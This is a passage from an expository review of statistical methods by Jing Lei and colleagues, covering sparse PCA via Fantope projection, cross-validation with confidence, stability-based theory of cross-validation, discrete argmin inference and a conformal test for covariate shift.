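Each relevant variable has d coordinates to estimate, and the log p term arises because the relevant variables are not known in advance. The factor σ² is λ₁λ_{d+1}/(λ_d − λ_{d+1})², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix in decreasing order. It is large when the last component in the subspace has only slightly more variance than the first one outside it.

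Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 0.1 for one component when σ² = 1 and there are 1,000 observations of 10,000 variables, 10 of which matter. The corresponding figure for ordinary PCA is pσ²/n = 10, which is uninformative because this error cannot exceed 1.

Vu and Lei assumed that the data had tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but they avoided a common assumption that variation outside the main components is equal in every direction. That assumption rules out the usual practice of rescaling all variables to the same variance before the analysis. Some earlier methods began by discarding the variables with the smallest variances, so they could not work on rescaled data.

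Nobody can compute their estimator for large problems. There are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose 10 variables out of 200, and *Nonconvex Statistical Optimization* (2014) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for a single component.

Vu, Cho and colleagues, in *Fantope Projection and Selection*, replaced it with a problem that a computer can solve. They describe a d-dimensional subspace by its projection matrix, which maps every point to the nearest point in the subspace. This matrix has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The set of these matrices is hard to search because a matrix between two members may not be in the set. For example, with two variables and one component, the matrix halfway between the projections onto the two axes has both eigenvalues equal to ½, so it is not a projection.

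The Fantope fills in the gaps. It contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d. The method looks for the matrix X in this set that maximises

⟨S, X⟩ − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the entries of X).

The first term is the variation in the sample covariance matrix S that X captures. The second is a penalty that pushes entries of X to exactly zero, and the user sets its strength, λ. Any local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at the wrong one. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the eigenvalues to bring the matrix back into the Fantope, then shrinks all entries towards zero, making the small ones exactly zero. The solution may not be a projection, but its d leading eigenvectors still span a subspace.

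Vu and colleagues proved that the error is at most of the order of s√(log p/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on the eigenvalues. Ignoring that factor, this is roughly √(s/d) times the best possible error. Fast methods probably can't avoid this gap. For one component, other researchers had shown in a closely related testing problem that no fast method can avoid a factor of √s if the planted clique problem is as hard as it seemed.

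The group tested the method on simulated data with 100 observations, 200 variables and five components, of which either 10 or 25 variables were relevant. They compared it with three methods that find one component at a time, removing each from the data before finding the next. The new method had the lowest error in every setting, but the difference was much smaller when each component used its own variables. With enough sparsity, all four methods did far better than ordinary PCA. The comparison may favor the new method somewhat, because the group used a single penalty for all five components in each competing method instead of tuning it separately for each component.

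The method can also use other matrices in place of the sample covariance, such as a matrix of Kendall's tau correlations. Kendall's tau measures how often two variables rise and fall together across pairs of observations. It uses only the order of the values, so taking logarithms does not change it and outliers have limited influence. With Kendall's tau, the error bound requires only independent draws from one distribution, the sparsity assumption and a gap between the eigenvalues, although what the components mean still depends on the distribution.

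In *Sparsistency and agnostic inference in sparse PCA* (2014), Lei and Vu studied when the Fantope method selects the right variables and what its results mean if the true principal components are not sparse, as may happen in practice.

Other researchers use the same relaxation without the sparsity penalty. *StablePCA* (2025) uses it to find components that several data sources share and gives a condition under which the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original.

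## Cross-validation and the comparison of black-box models

Many statistical methods require the user to make a choice, such as the number of communities in a network or the strength of a penalty. Cross-validation is a common way to make it. In the five-fold version, the user divides the data into five parts, fits each candidate model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The user then selects the model with the lowest average error.

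A model may have the lowest cross-validated error only by chance. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) cites an experiment by Rao and colleagues in which the labels were random, so the true error was 50%. After a search through 100,000 classifiers, the lowest cross-validated error was 16.8% on average.

### When noise picks the winner

In *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, Lei (2017) showed that the problem can arise with only two models. Suppose the outcomes are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Model B predicts the average of its training data, so it is always slightly worse.

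If 80 training outcomes average 0.1, B's true mean squared error is 1.01 and A's is 1. The difference that the user sees on the test data is

B's error − A's error = 0.1² − 2 × 0.1 × (average test outcome).

The first term is the real difference, 0.01. The second is noise, with a typical size of about 0.045 for 20 test outcomes. If the test outcomes happen to average 0.15, B looks better by 0.02.

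With four times as much training data as test data, B has the lower estimated error about 42% of the time. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this to about 21%. Increasing the sample from 100 observations to a million does not reduce it further, because the real difference in error and the noise shrink at the same rate.

Earlier theory suggested fitting the models on a tiny share of the data and testing them on the rest. With 1% for training, B would win only about 6% of the time. But models fitted on so little data are usually poor, and a penalty that suits a small sample may not suit the full sample.

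### Keeping every model that could be the best

Lei's alternative, cross-validation with confidence, gives the user a set of models instead of one winner. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2020. With a single split into training and test data, the procedure for each model M is:

1. On every test case, subtract each rival's loss from M's loss. A positive difference counts against M.
2. For each rival, divide the average difference by its standard error. Take the largest result, which is the strongest evidence that some rival predicts better than M.
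3. Find out how large this number could be by chance. Shift each rival's differences so that they average zero, multiply all the differences for each test case by one random Gaussian number, and compute the largest result again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Reject M if no more than 5% of the simulated results exceed the real one. Otherwise, keep it.

The test uses differences in error between models because similar models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the difference much less noisy than either model's error alone. Using the same random number for all competing models on a test case preserves the correlations between them. The five-fold version pools the differences from all the folds but centres them within each fold.

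In the two-model example, with a large sample and the same four-to-one split, the test rejects A about 3% of the time. A user who picks the simplest model in the set will therefore choose A about 97% of the time, compared with 58% for one who picks the model with the lowest error.

As the sample grows, the set contains the best of the fitted models with probability at least 95% and excludes clearly inferior ones. The best model is the candidate with the lowest true prediction error, so if all the candidates are poor, the set will contain only poor models. The guarantee is weaker than that of a conformal prediction set because it is approximate in finite samples and assumes that extreme losses are rare.

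Lei tested the method on a linear regression problem with 16 candidate models, choosing the simplest model in each set the method produced. With 40 observations, it did worse than its competitors, often leaving out variables that mattered. With 320, it chose the right variables every time, while ordinary cross-validation kept making mistakes however large the sample.

He also used it to tune the lasso, a regression method whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In simulations with 200 observations, 200 variables and 50 penalty strengths, the set typically contained four or five strengths and included the best one almost exactly 95% of the time. On data from 442 diabetes patients with 64 predictors, the set contained five of 50 strengths. When Lei repeatedly fitted models on 300 of the patients and tested them on the other 142, the simplest model in the set predicted about as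 well as the model chosen by ordinary cross-validation and used far fewer variables.

However, preferring simple models can reduce accuracy. Cory-Wright and Gómez compare Lei's method to the one-standard-error rule, which takes the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. They cite Chen and Yang's finding that this rule often improves variable selection but frequently makes predictions worse. Cory-Wright and Gómez's own method penalises unstable models and chooses the penalty's weight through a further round of cross-validation. On 13 datasets, it reduced the average squared error by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for decision trees.

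This objection applies to always choosing the simplest model, which Lei's method does not require. The set also contains the model that ordinary cross-validation selects, so a user who cares only about prediction can choose that one.

### How many communities?

In *Network Cross-Validation for Determining the Number of Communities in Network Data* (2014), Chen and Lei used cross-validation to choose the number of communities in a network, a number that Lei and Rinaldo's theorem on spectral clustering takes as known. As *Review on Determining the Number of Communities in Network Data* (2025) explains, Chen and Lei divide the nodes into equal groups at random and hold out only the links within a group. Leaving out whole nodes does not work well, because it also removes the links that reveal their communities. With 1,000 pupils in ten groups, for example, the analyst hides the friendships among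 100 pupils but still uses their friendships with the other 900 to help place them in communities. The analyst then chooses the number of communities that best predicts the hidden friendships.

### Why stability matters

To prove the 95% guarantee for five-fold cross-validation in the 2017 paper, Lei had to treat errors from different folds as independent. This left a gap in the theory, because each observation is a test case once and a training case four times, which makes the errors depend on one another.

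*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) builds a general theory on stability, the property that a fitted model changes little when one data point is replaced. If no single observation has much influence, the overlap between training sets matters little and the errors behave almost as if they were independent. Stability also helps address the difference between the models that five-fold cross-validation evaluates, which are fitted on 80% of the data, and the final model, which the user will usually refit on all of it.

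The monograph's first theorem, which goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff, is about leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single observation. Suppose losses lie between 0 and B, and removing one of n observations changes the loss on a new case by at most ε on average. Then

average of (estimated error − true error)² ≤ B²/n + 6Bε.

For losses between 0 and 1, with 10,000 observations and ε = 0.0001, the typical gap between estimated and true error is at most about 0.026. The bound does not depend on the model's complexity or inner workings, so it suits black-box models.

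Accurate error estimates are not enough to pick the better model. Both models in the two-model example are very stable, yet cross-validation often picks the wrong one. The monograph shows that five-fold cross-validation finds the better of two regression models as data accumulate if there is a lasting gap between them and the worse one's excess squared error shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The error shrinks that slowly for many flexible methods, but not for simple models with a fixed number of coefficients.

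Lei and Zhang developed rolling validation for models that update with each new observation. The method tests the current model on each observation before using that observation to update it. It resembles leave-one-out cross-validation, but under stability conditions it can find the better model, whereas leave-one-out can keep choosing the wrong one however much data there is.

Confidence sets also require knowing how the error estimates vary. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that these estimates are approximately Gaussian under weak stability conditions, which is enough to compare two models. Kissel and Lei (2022) handled many models at once in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison*, including cases with more models than observations. Their result justifies the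 five-fold version of cross-validation with confidence without assuming the folds are independent.

It needs stronger stability, however. The effect of replacing one observation must shrink faster than 1/√n, and the amount by which replacing a second observation changes that effect must shrink faster than 1/n^1.5. Even then, the bound on how far coverage can fall below 95% shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes at least 256 times as much data. In simulations, though, the method's sets kept at least 95% coverage.

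Ridge regression is stable under suitable conditions. So is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each observation, if the function it minimises is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets that condition. Lei describes stability as natural and often satisfied by reasonable methods, but these results do not establish it for neural networks, which generally do not meet the condition.

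Forward selection, which adds variables to a regression one at a time, can be unstable. Kissel and Lei simulated data with five equally important variables and stopped the procedure after three steps. Changing one observation could change which three variables it chose, and the 95% intervals for its error contained the true error less than 95% of the time at every sample size. When the procedure ran for five or seven steps, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew.

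Comparing two very good models remains difficult. The difference between their losses has to be stable relative to its own size, and this can fail if both models approach the truth at the usual 1/√n rate. Kissel and Lei acknowledged the problem and verified the condition for one family of regression models that use more terms as data accumulate, but they thought a general treatment would be hard, if possible at all. Lei's 2017 paper gives a partial answer for choosing variables in linear regression. Taking the simplest model in the set finds the right variables as the sample grows, provided that the 5% threshold is gradually lowered towards zero. The proof does not assume that the folds are independent.

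### Which of many options is truly best

*Winners with Confidence* (Zhang, Lee and Lei, 2024) studies a more general problem, discrete argmin inference. The task is to use noisy measurements of many options, such as models, policies or election candidates, to find those with the lowest true average, where many may be tied.

Testing each option against the best of the others is biased, because the one that looks best in the data has probably benefited from chance. Choosing the competitor without looking at the observation used for the comparison removes this bias, but the choice is unstable. If two competitors are close, changing one observation can replace one with the other, and the usual Gaussian calculation fails.

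The solution comes from differential privacy, where the "exponential mechanism" limits one person's influence by choosing an option at random, with better options more likely. Zhang and colleagues use those probabilities as weights and compare each option with a weighted average of its rivals:

weight of a rival ∝ exp(−λ × its average loss).

Suppose λ is 20 and three competing models have average losses of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.50. The first two get about 55% and 45% of the weight, and the third gets almost none. A small change that put the second model ahead of the first would barely alter the comparison. A larger λ concentrates the weight on the best competing models and makes it easier to exclude inferior ones, but λ must grow more slowly than √n to keep the method stable.

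As the data grow, each option that is truly best has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. If several options tie for best, the chance that the set contains all of them may be lower.

In spring 2023, students in Lei's class submitted 44 classifiers, which he evaluated on 183 cases. The new method kept an average of 36.4 as possibly the best, compared with 39 to 42 for three other methods. In 2024, with 39 classifiers and a much larger test set, it kept an average of 25.8, still a majority, compared with 30 to 37 for the others.

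The theory requires bounded losses and rules out options whose losses are exact combinations of one another. Identical classifiers submitted by two students, for example, would violate the second condition. Zhang and colleagues say that competing models are usually correlated, but not perfectly, and that the assumption is common in this field. In *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, Kim and Ramdas (2025) offer a method that allows strong dependence, any pattern of ties and any number of options, and requires little more than finite variance.

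Zhang and colleagues also require separate data for training the models and comparing them. They left open how to combine the confidence sets from different folds in cross-validation, where each fold takes a turn as the comparison data.

### Do two populations follow the same relation?

A hospital that wants to use another hospital's model may have older patients. Reweighting the original data can correct for this difference, but only if patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals. Hu and Lei (2020) developed a test of this condition in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*.

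The analyst first uses part of the data to train two classifiers that predict which hospital a patient comes from. One uses only the inputs, and its probabilities show how much more common a patient's inputs are at the second hospital than at the first. The other also uses the outcome. Combining the two classifiers' probabilities shows how much more likely the patient's outcome is at the first hospital than at the second, given the same inputs. This ratio is the patient's score.

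The analyst then ranks the score of a patient from the second hospital against those of, say, ten patients from the first. Patients from the first hospital count for more if their inputs are more typical of the second. If the relation is the same, the weighted rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it differs, the rank tends to be below ½. After repeating this for K patients, each with a fresh batch from the first hospital, the analyst calculates

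T = √(12K) × (½ − average rank)

and rejects the hypothesis of a common relation at the 5% level if T is at least 1.645. With 100 patients and an average rank of 0.45, T is 1.73, so the test rejects it.

The comparison of inputs must be accurate because it determines the weights, and wrong weights can cause false alarms. Errors in the score only make real differences harder to detect. If the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, the weights are all equal and even a poor score gives a valid test.

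In simulations, random forests estimated the weights badly and produced too many false alarms in every setting. Logistic regression and neural networks kept false alarms close to 5% when they had enough data. Hu and Lei suggest checking the input classifier on new cases and distrusting the test if the classifier is often wrong. But a classifier will also be wrong about half the time if the two hospitals have similar patients, and nearly equal weights are then correct. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends the test by weighting the cases differently.

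### Lei on neural networks

In the abstract for his 2024 Medallion Lecture, Lei credits neural networks with unprecedented success in prediction and calls them "quintessential examples" of black-box models. He asks how to understand their uncertainty and how to use them reliably in statistical inference. According to the abstract, the talk has two topics, confidence sets for models and the two-population test. Lei lists the talk on his university site under discrete argmin inference. In his 2025 monograph, he describes the combination of complex data and opaque models as a new challenge for statistics.
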